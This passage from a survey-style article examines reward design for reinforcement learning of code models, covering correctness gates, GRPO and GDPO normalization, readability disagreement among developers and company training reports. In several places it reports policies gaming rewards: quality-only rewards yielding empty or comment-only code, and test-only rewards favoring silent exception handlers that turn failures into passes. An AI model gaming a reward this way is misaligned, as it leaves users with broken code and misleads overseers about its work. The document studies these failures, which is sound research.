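| Correctness gate | 0.2F + 0.3T, plus 0.5Q only if T = 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
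| Product | T × Q | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Ordered priorities | Q if T = 1, otherwise T − 1 | −1 | −0.50 | 0.33 |
| Separately normalized advantages | 0.3A(T) + 0.5A(Q) | −0.01 | 0.35 | −0.34 |

In the last row, A is the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the three programs' average. The format score doesn't affect A because it is the same for all three.

The weighted sum ranks the correct program last. The gate reverses the order by taking away the empty program's 0.5 for quality.

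Changing the weights can also correct the ranking, but they have to be very unequal. Suppose a task has ten tests. One program passes nine of them with perfect quality, and another passes all ten with a quality score near zero. The second is sure to get the higher reward only if the weight on tests is more than ten times the weight on quality.

Masud and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums of rewards are common in reinforcement learning for software tasks. They consider these sums fragile, because a score that varies with every answer can outweigh test results that rarely change. They recommend a gate instead, and ask researchers to report how much the results depend on the weights.

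*ReCode* (2025), which the survey cites as Posterior-GRPO, uses this kind of gate. A reward model scores the policy's reasoning, but the score counts only when the resulting code is correct. Correct answers can still receive different rewards, depending on their reasoning.

A gate gives no quality signal on tasks where no answer passes. Lowering the threshold would help, but if passing half of the tests opened the gate, the half-working program would score 0.85 and win again. There is also some evidence against rewarding partial success at all. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) compared rewards based on the share of tests passed with all-or-nothing rewards. Partial credit gave the policy more to learn from on hard problems but did not reliably improve the final results. Li and colleagues explain that passing more tests is a poor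 measure of progress toward a fully correct program, and that partly correct answers in one group can push the policy in opposite directions.

The product T × Q gives the empty program zero, but it ranks the half-working program above the correct one. If quality is a yes-or-no score, a correct program with one missing type annotation also gets zero, the same as an empty one. Setting a floor under the quality factor, as in T × (0.8 + 0.2Q), solves both problems here. The correct program gets 0.87 and the half-working one gets 0.50. If tests are all-or-nothing, this formula is a gate that rewards only programs that pass every test.

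### What GRPO does to the weights

GRPO updates the policy according to each answer's advantage, which for an answer with reward r is:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four answers to a task all pass, and their quality scores are 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.0087, so the last answer's advantage is 0.015/0.0087 = 1.73. Now suppose that tests alone set the reward and only one of four answers passes, for rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.433, and the passing answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73. GRPO reinforces a quality difference of 0.02 as strongly as the difference between working and broken code. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation slightly differently and get 1.5 in both cases.)

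The weight on quality makes no difference in the first group, where all the answers pass, because multiplying the quality scores by 0.5 or by 0.01 changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, apart from a tiny constant that many implementations add to the bottom. A trainer who gives quality a small weight as a precaution therefore still gets full-sized quality updates from such groups. These groups become more common as the policy improves, so quality has a growing influence on training even though its weight never changes.

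When test results vary within a group, the reward component with the larger spread tends to dominate. *Decomposer* notes that this can happen even when several components have substantial weights.

One possible remedy is not to divide by the standard deviation. The advantages in the two groups above would then be 0.015 and 0.75, a fiftyfold difference. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Nvidia on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the output format. Without the division, none of the model's outputs had the correct format on the final benchmark, compared with 76% after ordinary GRPO.

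Their own method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the weighted results, and then normalizes the totals across the training batch. In the all-passing group above, the tests contribute nothing and quality contributes 1.73 times its weight. A weight of 0.1 then keeps this group's update small compared with the updates from groups where the test results differ, as long as the batch contains such groups.

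GDPO also preserves distinctions that a summed reward can lose. Suppose two answers are scored with two yes-or-no rewards, one for passing the tests and one for having no findings. Ordinary GRPO gives the better answer the same advantage whether it wins on both rewards or wins on one and ties on the other, whereas GDPO gives it twice as much for winning on both.

But the last row of the table shows that GDPO does not put correctness first. In a group with three correct programs that each have W = 2 and one empty program, the empty program is as far above average on quality as it is below average on tests. With equal weights, the two parts cancel for every answer, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

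Liu and colleagues therefore also tried a gate, in an experiment on mathematics. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for correct answers and for keeping its responses within 4,000 tokens. Length was much easier to learn. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often responses ran over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. With the gate, the model earned the length reward only when its answer was also correct. These are the results on AIME, a set of competition problems:

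| | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO combined with a gate improved on the starting model's accuracy. Length is a simpler target than readability, but like a linter score, it is much easier to satisfy than the tests.

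The researchers also trained the model to write code, using one reward for the share of tests passed and a gated reward for short responses. On four benchmarks, the share of tests passed was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher with GDPO than with GRPO. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two versions passed about equally many tests, but GDPO's code had fewer errors and its responses exceeded the length limit less often. The researchers did not measure readability.

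### REAL: tests plus a type checker

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), which presents the REAL system, gives the clearest evidence on what each part of a combined reward does. It compares Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes trained with tests alone, with quality alone, and with both. The comparisons use two sets of security tasks and APPS+, a set of programming problems for studying maintainability (2,038 for training and 519 for evaluation).

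On APPS+, each answer went through these steps:

1. Mypy checked the program. The quality score was 1 if it found nothing and 0 otherwise.
2. The tests ran, and the share that passed became the correctness score.
3. The two scores formed a weighted sum, αQ + (1 − α)T. The paper's overview describes averaging them, which means α = 0.5.
4. A program that did not run got −1 instead.
5. PPO updated the policy.

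This reward has no gate. With α = 0.5, an empty program that runs without an error would score 0.5, the same as a correct program with one missing annotation. A clean program that passes half of the tests would score 0.75, which is higher than the correct program's score.

The table gives the share of APPS+ tasks on which the model's program passed every test, had no Mypy findings, or did both:

| Model and reward | Correct | Clean | Both |
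|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, before training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| Tests and quality | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 3 billion, before training | 49.9% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
| Tests only | 56.1% | 14.6% | 11.4% |
| Quality only | 46.6% | 93.8% | 44.3% |
| Tests and quality | 55.5% | 92.7% | 52.4% |
| 7 billion, before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
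| Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Tests and quality | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Training with the quality-only reward reduced the number of tasks the smallest model solved from 102 to 23 out of 519, even though nearly all of its programs then passed Mypy. The 7-billion-parameter model lost only 2.5 percentage points of correctness, which could be chance on a test of this size, and 54.1% of its programs were both correct and clean.

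The smallest model lost the most correctness, as OLMo did in Robeyns and Aitchison's experiment. This may be because a weak model writes few working programs that it could simply annotate, but that is a guess, since the paper doesn't describe the failing programs.

The researchers do report that in early quality-only runs on PurpleLLaMA, a security dataset, the policy learned to produce empty code or only comments. They added the test reward for this reason. The APPS+ results suggest that quality-only rewards can cause collapse but don't always do so, and that the risk depends on the model and the task.

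The combined reward worked well at all three sizes, even without a gate. At 7 billion parameters, it matched the correctness of training on tests alone and raised the share of correct programs that were also clean from 18% to 93%. It also did better on the combined measure than fine-tuning on clean reference solutions (46.6%) or asking for maintainable code in the prompt (16.0%).

The size of the gain is weak evidence about readability, though, because the same detector was used to compute the training reward and to classify programs as clean, and nobody rated the code. Before training, Mypy reported problems in most programs at every model size. A model that learned to annotate its functions would remove many of these problems at once. This would also explain why the quality-only reward took the 7-billion-parameter model most of the way to 62.0%.

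### D-LiFT: accuracy first

Zou, Cai and colleagues had good reason to rank accuracy first in D-LiFT, which makes decompiled code easier to read. When they asked three small models to improve the readability of 1,025 functions that the decompiler had reconstructed accurately, the models broke between 34% and 54% of them. In one example, a larger model, GPT-o4-mini, gave a function better names and a simpler loop but made it check for the wrong error code.

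As Zou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *D-LiFT*, define it, a function's score depends on the first check it fails:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| The code does not compile | −3 |
| It returns different values from the original program | −2 |
| It makes a different number of calls to outside functions | −1.5 |
| It passes all three checks | A readability score between −1 and 1 |

The behavior checks use symbolic execution, which treats a function's inputs as unknowns and works out what the code would do for many values at once. The readability score compares the new version with the decompiler's own output. A quarter of the score comes from Buse and Weimer's model and the rest from R2I, a measure designed for decompiled code. Even the worst readability score is higher than −1.5, so no readability score can make up for a failed check.

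GRPO's advantages also depend on the distances between scores. Suppose a group has one version that doesn't compile and two correct ones with readability scores of 0.2 and 0.6. Their advantages are −1.41, 0.58 and 0.83, so the less readable correct version is reinforced about 70% as strongly as the more readable one. If the first version were also correct and scored 0.4, the other two would have advantages of −1.22 and 1.22. The policy therefore learns mostly about correctness while failures are common, and mostly about readability once they are rare. This order is sensible, but it depends on the size of the penalties.

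Zou and colleagues trained three models of up to 3 billion parameters on 300 functions. On 725 other accurate functions, they compared each trained model with its untrained version. The table shows how many functions scored higher or lower after training, and which part of the score changed:

| Model | Accuracy, higher | Accuracy, lower | Readability, higher | Readability, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
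| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 153 | 27 | 202 | 132 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 105 | 14 | 256 | 116 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 154 | 28 | 114 | 150 |

Accuracy improved for all three models. Readability improved on balance for the two Qwen models, but for Llama, more functions lost readability than gained it. The paper's main result, that the trained models improved 55.3% more functions than the untrained ones, is therefore due in large part to their breaking fewer functions. The researchers used the same score to train the models and to measure the results, and they did not ask people to read the rewritten code.

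The order of the penalties can also reward the wrong thing. When the decompiler's output didn't compile, the models sometimes fixed the compile error but introduced a subtle mistake in behavior, and the score went up. This version may be worse for an analyst, because a compile error at least shows that something is wrong.

This design doesn't transfer directly to most code models. D-LiFT compares each rewrite with an existing program, and even then its checks could not analyze about a fifth of the functions. When a model writes new code, there is usually no existing program to compare it with, so correctness can only be checked with tests.

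### When the goals support each other, and when they conflict

Quality rewards can improve correctness when the same mistake hurts both. For example, Mypy reports a function that tries to divide text by a number, and that function will also crash. REAL's smallest model solved 30.6% of the APPS+ tasks with the combined reward and 25.1% with tests alone, perhaps because Mypy's findings gave it something to learn from when every answer failed. In Kadam's comparison of thirteen current models, those that solved more new contest problems also had far fewer maintainability findings per line (a correlation of −0.96). The models differed in ability, so this correlation doesn't show that training for one improves the other.

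REAL's security experiments show that rewarding correctness alone can make code less secure, and that rewarding security as well can reduce correctness. On SafeSQL, a set of database tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote queries with no detected vulnerability 88.2% of the time before training, but only 5.9% of the time after training on tests alone. Pasting a user's input straight into a query is a simple way to pass the tests, and nothing in the reward discouraged it. The combined reward raised the figure to 100% and lowered correctness by about one percentage point. On the other security set, the smallest model lost much more correctness, solving 58.5% of the tasks with the combined reward compared with 73.2% with tests alone. The legibility tax in prover-verifier training is a similar loss.

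Kadam's results with his own combined reward show how the choice of benchmark can affect the apparent loss of correctness. One of his two Gemma 4 models scored 3.7 points higher on HumanEval+ after training, which is within the margin of error. The other lost between 7.7 and 10.6 points with all three training methods, including plain fine-tuning, so the loss was not specific to the combined reward. Neither model changed significantly on contests held after its training data ended, though a loss of less than about six points could have gone undetected there. Kadam suggests that the second model may have already seen HumanEval+ problems, or that it started so close to a perfect score that any change was likely to be a drop.

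Rewards can also interfere with each other when they are introduced together. Ouyang and colleagues put their rewards on a common scale and added them up, then tried introducing them in stages: format, valid syntax, Pylint and finally tests. The policy moved to the next stage once its average score on the current one reached a threshold. For DiffuCoder, a diffusion model, the results were:

| Training | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
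|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 13.4% |
| Four rewards added together | 57.3% | 6.5% |
| The same rewards in stages | 64.6% | 13.8% |

The stages avoided most of the damage but produced hardly any gain over the untrained model on these two benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, was affected less. Its HumanEval score went from 88.4% to 87.2% with the sum and to 90.2% with the stages. Each result comes from one training run, so the smaller differences may not be real.

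None of these methods protects behavior that the tests don't cover. Suppose that `order_total` should reject negative quantities, and the policy writes this check inside the loop:

```python
if quantity < 0:
    raise ValueError("Quantity cannot be negative")
```

The check adds two lines and a decision point, which lowers the Maintainability Index and raises both complexity scores. If no test includes a negative quantity, the version without the check also passes, and a reward based on any of these scores will favor it even with a correctness gate. The gate can prevent this only if the trainer adds such a test.

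## Whose readability: one standard, or one for each reader and codebase

A correctness gate determines when quality counts toward the reward, but the trainer must still decide whose idea of quality to use. One reward can work for everyone if developers largely agree about which code is readable. Otherwise, a policy trained on it will suit some readers at the expense of others.

The case for a single standard is that all readers share the same limits on memory and attention. Nobody can keep many variables in mind at once, so deep nesting and long functions should slow down nearly everyone. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues, 2024) cites a brain-imaging study in which longer code and larger vocabularies put more load on programmers' working memory.

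The opposing view is that readability depends on the reader's experience and main language, the task, and the conventions of the surrounding code. The two-line `order_total` is easy for someone who writes Python comprehensions every day but harder for a Java developer. Even `x[2]` is clear enough in a project where every function refers to cancelled lines that way.

### What an averaged reward can learn

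A simple model has room for both views:

rating = quality of the snippet + leniency of the rater + fit between snippet and rater + noise

Leniency is how generous a person's marks are in general. Fit is how much better or worse a snippet suits this person than it suits the average rater. Noise is whatever would change if the same person rated the snippet again. Suppose two developers rate two versions of `order_total` from 1 to 5, with no noise:

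| | Quality | Leniency | Fit | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer, two-line version | 3.0 | +0.5 | +0.8 | 4.3 |
| First developer, spelled-out version | 3.6 | +0.5 | −0.2 | 3.9 |
| Second developer, two-line version | 3.0 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 1.7 |
| Second developer, spelled-out version | 3.6 | −0.5 | +0.2 | 3.3 |

The average ratings, 3.0 and 3.6, equal the quality scores. A reward fitted to these averages favors the spelled-out version, although the first developer prefers the other one.

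Averaging many ratings removes most of the noise. Leniency cancels out when everyone rates every snippet, or when each person compares two snippets directly. Fit also averages to zero, because it is defined relative to the average rater. A reward model trained on averaged ratings can therefore learn only the quality term, which is how well a snippet suits the people who rated it, or how well it suits students if all the raters were students.

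### How closely developers agree

In the studies by Buse and Weimer and by Dorn, one person's ratings had a correlation of about 0.5 with the average. Squaring this suggests that shared quality explains about a quarter of the variation in one person's ratings, and that noise and how well the code suits that person explain the rest. A rater's leniency doesn't affect the correlation. The average of 120 such raters would still have a correlation of about 0.98 with the average of another 120, so a readability model can predict averages well and still be a poor guide to what any one developer thinks.

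The 390 programmers who judged ChatGPT's Java programs agreed even less. Sergeyuk and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Differences in experience don't seem to be the main cause, since alpha was also low among programmers at the same level, at 0.04 for beginners, 0.10 for intermediate programmers and 0.16 for advanced ones.

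The same research group then asked ten JetBrains developers who had worked on a shared codebase to rate 30 of these programs. This time, agreement on readability, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.78. Agreement was highest for code structure (0.81) and nesting (0.80), and lower for naming (0.67) and the use of familiar patterns (0.53). The researchers suggest that a model may match developers' idea of readability only within one company or a like-minded group.

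That comparison is weaker than it looks because the two surveys used different scales and statistics, and programmers in the first rated only seven programs each on average. The second paper also doesn't specify whether 0.78 describes a single developer's ratings or the average of all ten. If it describes the average, the figure for a single developer is only about 0.26, close to the one quarter implied by the older studies. A shared codebase may well bring developers' views closer together, but these surveys don't show that it does.

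Raters in Mokhova and colleagues' study agreed somewhat about readability but hardly at all about comments, so there is little shared opinion on which to train a single reward for comments. The agreement on readability may be overstated, because the researchers used a formula to choose pairs that clearly differed. They chose not to report a standard agreement coefficient because they did not want to treat matters of taste as having a right answer. In a separate survey, 25 engineers said that all four qualities in the study depend partly on the requirements of the company or project.

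Mokhova and colleagues also had language models rate the same pairs. GPT-5 mini's readability ratings had nearly the same distribution as people's, but on individual pairs they were 1.56 points from the human average, while two people typically differed by 1.49. A model judge can evidently reproduce the distribution of developers' ratings without predicting how they will rate a particular piece of code.

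### Predicting one developer's ratings

If fit with the reader matters, a model that knows something about the reader should predict readability ratings better than one that doesn't. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two of the older sets of Java ratings, Buse and Weimer's and Scalabrino's. The researchers sorted the ratings into three labels (unreadable, neutral and readable) and tried to predict the label for each person's rating.

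They first calculated how well a general model could do if it always gave the label that most raters chose. It would match individual raters' labels only 64% of the time on Scalabrino's data and 47% on Buse and Weimer's. Scalabrino's readability model, retrained on other people's labels, already reached 58% on Scalabrino's data, so a better general model could add little there.

For the personalized version, the researchers showed GPT-4o three snippets with the target developer's own labels, then asked it to label the rest. They chose the three in several ways, including picking those that other raters disagreed about most. The table shows the average F1 score across the three labels:

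| Model | Scalabrino's data | Buse and Weimer's data |
|---|---|---|
| Scalabrino's model, no personal examples | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, three personal examples | 0.38 | 0.34–0.35 |

Personalization did not beat the general model, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Scalabrino's model was trained on other people's ratings of other snippets in the same dataset, while GPT-4o was not. With no examples, GPT-4o scored 0.35 on Scalabrino's data, so three examples may have helped it slightly. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

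The researchers then looked for contradictions in 384 pairs of snippets from each dataset. The same developer had labeled both snippets in a pair, and the researchers checked whether anything in the code could explain the two labels, even a reason they disagreed with. They found no explanation for 32% of the pairs from Buse and Weimer's data and 23% of those from Scalabrino's. In one case, a developer had called one snippet neutral and a very similar one readable. Some of what looks like personal taste is therefore noise, and no model can learn it. Vitale and colleagues recommend basing future datasets on a more objective measure, such as reading time.

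### When six developers in ten prefer style A

Suppose 60% of developers prefer style A and 40% prefer style B. A Bradley–Terry preference model gives A a reward only about 0.41 higher than B's, but a policy that maximizes the reward will write A for everyone, including the 40% who prefer B, because A always scores higher.

Trainers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which can preserve some variety. With the usual penalty of strength β, if style A's reward is 0.41 higher than style B's, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(0.41/β). If the starting model writes both styles equally often, the best policy writes A 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. GRPO also pushes toward uniformity, because its scaling gives a reward lead of 0.41 the same effect as a lead of 4 when the answers in a group differ only in style.

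Whether this result is bad depends on where the 60% comes from. If every developer slightly prefers A and chooses it six times in ten, writing A for everyone is right. But the pooled data would look the same if 60% of developers always chose A and the rest always chose B. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same pairs more than once.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly each person prefers a style. If style B adds one minute per function for the 60% majority and style A adds five for the 40% minority, A wastes more time overall (an average of 2 minutes per developer, compared with 0.6), but the fitted model still scores A higher.

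Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyze this problem in general. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who is choosing. They prove that, when every pair of options is compared equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, which is an option's average chance of being chosen over the others. This can rank one option above another that most people prefer. For example, `order_total` could have three versions: A has no comments, B has a docstring, and C has a docstring and a comment on every line.

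- 60% of developers want as few comments as possible and rank them A, B, C.
- 40% want some explanation and rank them B, C, A.

A beats both B and C 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. The fitted model therefore scores B about 0.31 higher than A, although most developers prefer A to B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 paper on learning and voting, describes this as a known failure of the training objective, in which an option that beats every other one head to head can still lose.

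Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In an experiment on chatbot preferences, the range showed where two groups of raters had followed different instructions. A trainer could use the same method to find aspects of code that developers disagree about, such as comments, and exclude those aspects from the reward. The researchers did not test the method on code.

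### The codebase as the standard

A project's conventions may be a better target than individual taste. Everyone who works on the project reads the same code, and the repository contains far more evidence than three ratings.

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RepoNorm, a system that extracts such conventions. It records each one as a rule, along with the files it covers, when it applies and any exceptions. Some rules come from contribution guides, and others from patterns in the code. In Jinja, a Python library for templates, RepoNorm might first infer that every filter that reduces a list to one value returns a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. But `sum` returns zero and `join` returns an empty string, so RepoNorm narrows the rule to filters that pick out one element. A reward based on the broader rule would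 penalize correct code.

He and colleagues gave the rules to three coding models as guidance, without training the models on them. Across 121 tasks, compliance with contribution requirements rose by 32% to 45% relative to no guidance, and overall compliance rose by 7% to 11%. The gains in correctness were not statistically significant. In a sample, 86% of the extracted rules were accurate, so a reward based on them would include about one inaccurate rule in seven. Many of the rules also have little to do with readability. For example, one patch for Jinja passed all 171 functional checks but broke a rule that required updating the changelog.

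Another approach is to write a rubric for each task after reading the repository. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, introduced it for choosing among candidate patches, and present such checks as a possible reward for reinforcement learning. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, tested whether the scores are a good measure of a patch:

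1. An agent explores the repository as it stood before the change and writes yes-or-no criteria, typically about ten, with weights from 1 to 3.
2. A judge sees the task, the patch and the criteria, but not the repository or the weights.
3. The score is the total weight of the criteria the patch meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

A patch that meets the first two criteria of a rubric weighted 3, 2 and 1 scores 5/6, or 0.83. On 400 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a patch that passed the tests had, on average, an 82.6% chance of outscoring one that failed. Writing a rubric cost about $0.25, and judging a patch cost about half a cent.

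These rubrics barely assess readability, despite their name. Their criteria cover which files change, whether the patch does what the issue asks, side effects, and runtime behavior. The instructions require criteria that any correct implementation can meet, so a terse patch and a more explicit one should usually score the same. To reward readability, a trainer would have to add criteria for the project's style.

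The scores would also be an unsteady reward. Writing a new rubric for the same task changed a patch's score by 0.11 on average and often changed the ranking of patches. GRPO could use one rubric for the whole group, but the answers GRPO reinforced would then depend on that rubric's quirks. The judge also made mistakes. Of four patches that made the same one-line change to a settings file, three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24.

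*Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to style. Its agent attempts a past change without seeing the real solution, compares its attempt with what the project merged, and writes down what it should have done differently. It consults these notes on later tasks, and its weights don't change. In the setup where the notes reduced length the most, the agent's patches were 69% longer than the merged ones, compared with 159% without the notes. In one of the other three setups, the notes made patches slightly longer. The evaluation used only seven test tasks, all from one repository.

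Review history is a riskier source for a reward. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) predicted pull request acceptance with an F1 score above 0.95, using only information available when each request was opened. Textual clarity and metadata were among the best predictors. A reward model trained on merge decisions could therefore learn to recognize well-presented pull requests instead of clear code. A merged patch may also be clear because a reviewer helped with it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests, reports that 15.4% of the merged ones had needed explicit reviewer involvement.

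The text of review comments is more specific, but *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) trains a model to write such comments rather than code. It rewards the model for comments similar to those of real reviewers, or for comments that a second model can easily act on.

### Conforming to a poor codebase

A reward for following local conventions will also reward bad ones. Suppose twenty functions in a project refer to order lines by position, as in `x[2]`. The terse `order_total` then matches the codebase better than the spelled-out one. Matching it can be reasonable, since the current maintainers know what `x[2]` means and may find a mixture of styles confusing. But a new developer will have to work it out, and each new function in that style makes the habit harder to change. The reward would also discourage the model from replacing the old style, even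 when that is the task.

Models can make this worse. Liu and colleagues found that overly broad exception handlers were the most common flaw in code committed by AI assistants. If enough of these handlers stay in a repository, a system that infers conventions from the code may treat them as the local norm and reward the next policy for adding more.

RepoNorm looks for counterexamples and checks whether a rule is useful to contributors, but a widespread bad habit might pass both checks. Li and colleagues used only commits that experts had reviewed and approved, which is a stronger safeguard but rules out many repositories. A trainer could also reward compliance with written rules directly, but reward compliance with inferred rules only after a maintainer has approved them. General checks for dead code or misleading names could still apply everywhere, regardless of local conventions.

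### One reward, many rewards, or instructions

A universal reward has the most supporting data and works where developers agree. The evidence supports it better for nesting and structure than for comments. In the example above, it gives 60% of developers the style they prefer.

A reward that depends on the reader or project could do better, even with unreliable information. Suppose each choice a developer makes matches their true preference 75% of the time. Following a single choice would give 75% of developers the right style, and following the majority of three choices would give 84% the right style. But this is for one preference, and Sergeyuk and colleagues identified twelve aspects of readability. A model can't learn much about all twelve from three examples, which may partly explain why personalization failed in Vitale's experiment.

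The reward model would need little modification. *Themis* already puts the quality criterion in the prompt, and a trainer could add a description of the reader or project there. Existing personalized generators condition the policy instead. *MPCODER* (2024) learns a representation of each user's style from their code and from a style checker, and *Style2Code* (2025) takes a style vector from an example. Both aim to reproduce a person's style, but people don't always find code written in their own style easiest to read.

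The third option is to train one general model and tell it at inference time what the reader wants. Projects already do this with instruction files, and *TOM-SWE* (2025) describes an agent that keeps a profile of each developer, with entries such as "Always add type annotations". Instructions are easy to inspect and change, and they need no retraining.

Inferring those instructions from a developer's past behavior has had mixed results. Huang, Du and Lan (2026), in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, used 206 recorded sessions from 13 developers. They had a model turn some of each developer's sessions into written guidance, then replayed other sessions with a simulated developer. A judge scored how well the agent completed each task, out of 100:

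| Guidance given to the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.27 |
| Based on the same developer | 67.64 |
| Based on a different developer | 67.75 |
| Based on all the developers | 68.38 |

Only the guidance based on all developers was significantly better than no guidance. Guidance based on another developer helped as much as guidance based on the developer's own history, so most of the benefit probably came from advice that would suit anyone. Personalized guidance worked better when the developer's history included several closely related tasks. The experiment doesn't show that personal style is unimportant, because the scores measure task completion rather than readability and the shared guidance drew on more data.

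On this evidence, a trainer should limit the universal reward to features that most developers agree on, and let the project or the reader specify matters such as comment density. This requires a policy that can still write in more than one style. A reward that always favors one style can train that ability away, so training should include tasks that require other styles and reward the policy for using them.

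## What model developers report about rewarding code quality

Several companies say they have trained coding models to write code that not only passes tests but that developers would accept. Their models are much larger than those in most published experiments, and many developers already use them. But the companies usually disclose more about their goals than about how they rewarded quality or what effect the reward had.

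### Style as a stated goal

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) presents codex-1, a version of the o3 model trained for software engineering. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train the model to write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR [pull request] preferences". OpenAI (2025) repeated this description in a system card addendum published the same day.

OpenAI says that codex-1 consistently writes cleaner patches than o3. Its evidence is a single example, in which both models fix the same bug in astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The announcement does not explain how style entered the reward. Either a judge with a rubric or a reward model trained on reviewers' choices would fit OpenAI's description.

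According to VentureBeat, Embiricos, speaking for OpenAI, said the company had trained codex-1 to infer style from existing code because style "matters as much as correctness". This suggests a reward for matching the codebase rather than one universal standard. But OpenAI also instructs codex-1, in its published system message, to follow the conventions in a project's AGENTS.md file, so a user who sees it match a project's style can't tell how much of that comes from training.

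Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an investor's summary of an interview with the developers, describes extensive training in the "taste and preferences" of professional programmers. Its examples are matching code style, writing good pull request descriptions, creating thorough tests and producing code that a project could merge. Only some of these concern readability. Pansuriya and colleagues' results on pull request acceptance suggest that a well-written description can help a patch get merged even when the code is hard to follow.

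Reports on other companies' models and on later releases emphasize realistic training tasks. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, on work such as debugging, adding tests and large refactors. Cursor, which makes a code editor, took a similar approach with its Composer models. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes further pretraining on code, followed by reinforcement learning in a close imitation of the real editor. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 was trained the same way and lists some of the model's training data as undisclosed. Training on realistic tasks still doesn't reward clear code if only tests determine the reward.

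Cosine, which trains a coding model called Lumen Outpost, says it made reducing "slop" a main target of its latest reinforcement learning. It uses "slop" to mean low-quality changes that pass local tests but add complexity and duplication to the codebase. This goal is more specific than "human style" and closer to maintainability.

### Rubrics among the graders at Cognition

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has said more about its signal. Teo, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing SWE-1.5*, list three kinds of grader in the tasks they used for reinforcement learning:

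- ordinary tests, such as unit and integration tests
- rubrics for code quality and for the approach the model took
- an agent that uses a web browser to check whether a finished feature works

Many tasks used all three. Senior engineers and open-source maintainers helped design the tasks. Experts then looked for ways to earn a high reward without doing the work, a process Teo and colleagues call "reward hardening". They report that several rounds exposed many gaps in the tests and that wrong solutions then passed much less often, but they don't report a similar result for the quality rubrics.

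They introduced the rubrics because of a side effect they attribute to test-only rewards, which is that models write overly verbose code with too many try-catch blocks. It is easy to see how this could happen with exception handlers. Suppose a policy adds one inside the loop of `order_total`:

```python
try:
    subtotal += price * quantity * factor
except Exception:
    pass
```

If a price is missing, this version silently leaves the item out and undercharges the customer. When the tests contain only valid orders, the handler doesn't change the results. If a test includes a missing price and checks that the function skips it, the handler turns a failure into a pass. A test-only reward therefore sometimes favors such handlers and rarely penalizes them.

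Verbosity may also come from the training algorithm. Kadam cites research showing that a bias in GRPO's objective lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones, but he knows of no study that directly measures whether longer reasoning leads to longer code. If it does, trainers might reduce verbosity by correcting this bias as well as by grading the code.

Teo and colleagues don't say how much the rubrics count toward the reward. They also don't compare SWE-1.5 with a version trained without the rubrics or measure the quality of its code. They describe the training as relatively small in scale and expect stronger effects on code quality in later models. Cognition's engineers also used the model in their own work and adjusted it based on that experience, so any improvement in code quality would not have come from the rubrics alone.

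### Side effects in how the agent works

Cognition's next posts concern the agent's behavior more than its code. The company says in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that with more reinforcement learning, the model learned to think harder and take more steps on difficult problems. But Cognition's staff also saw it overthink and check its work excessively.

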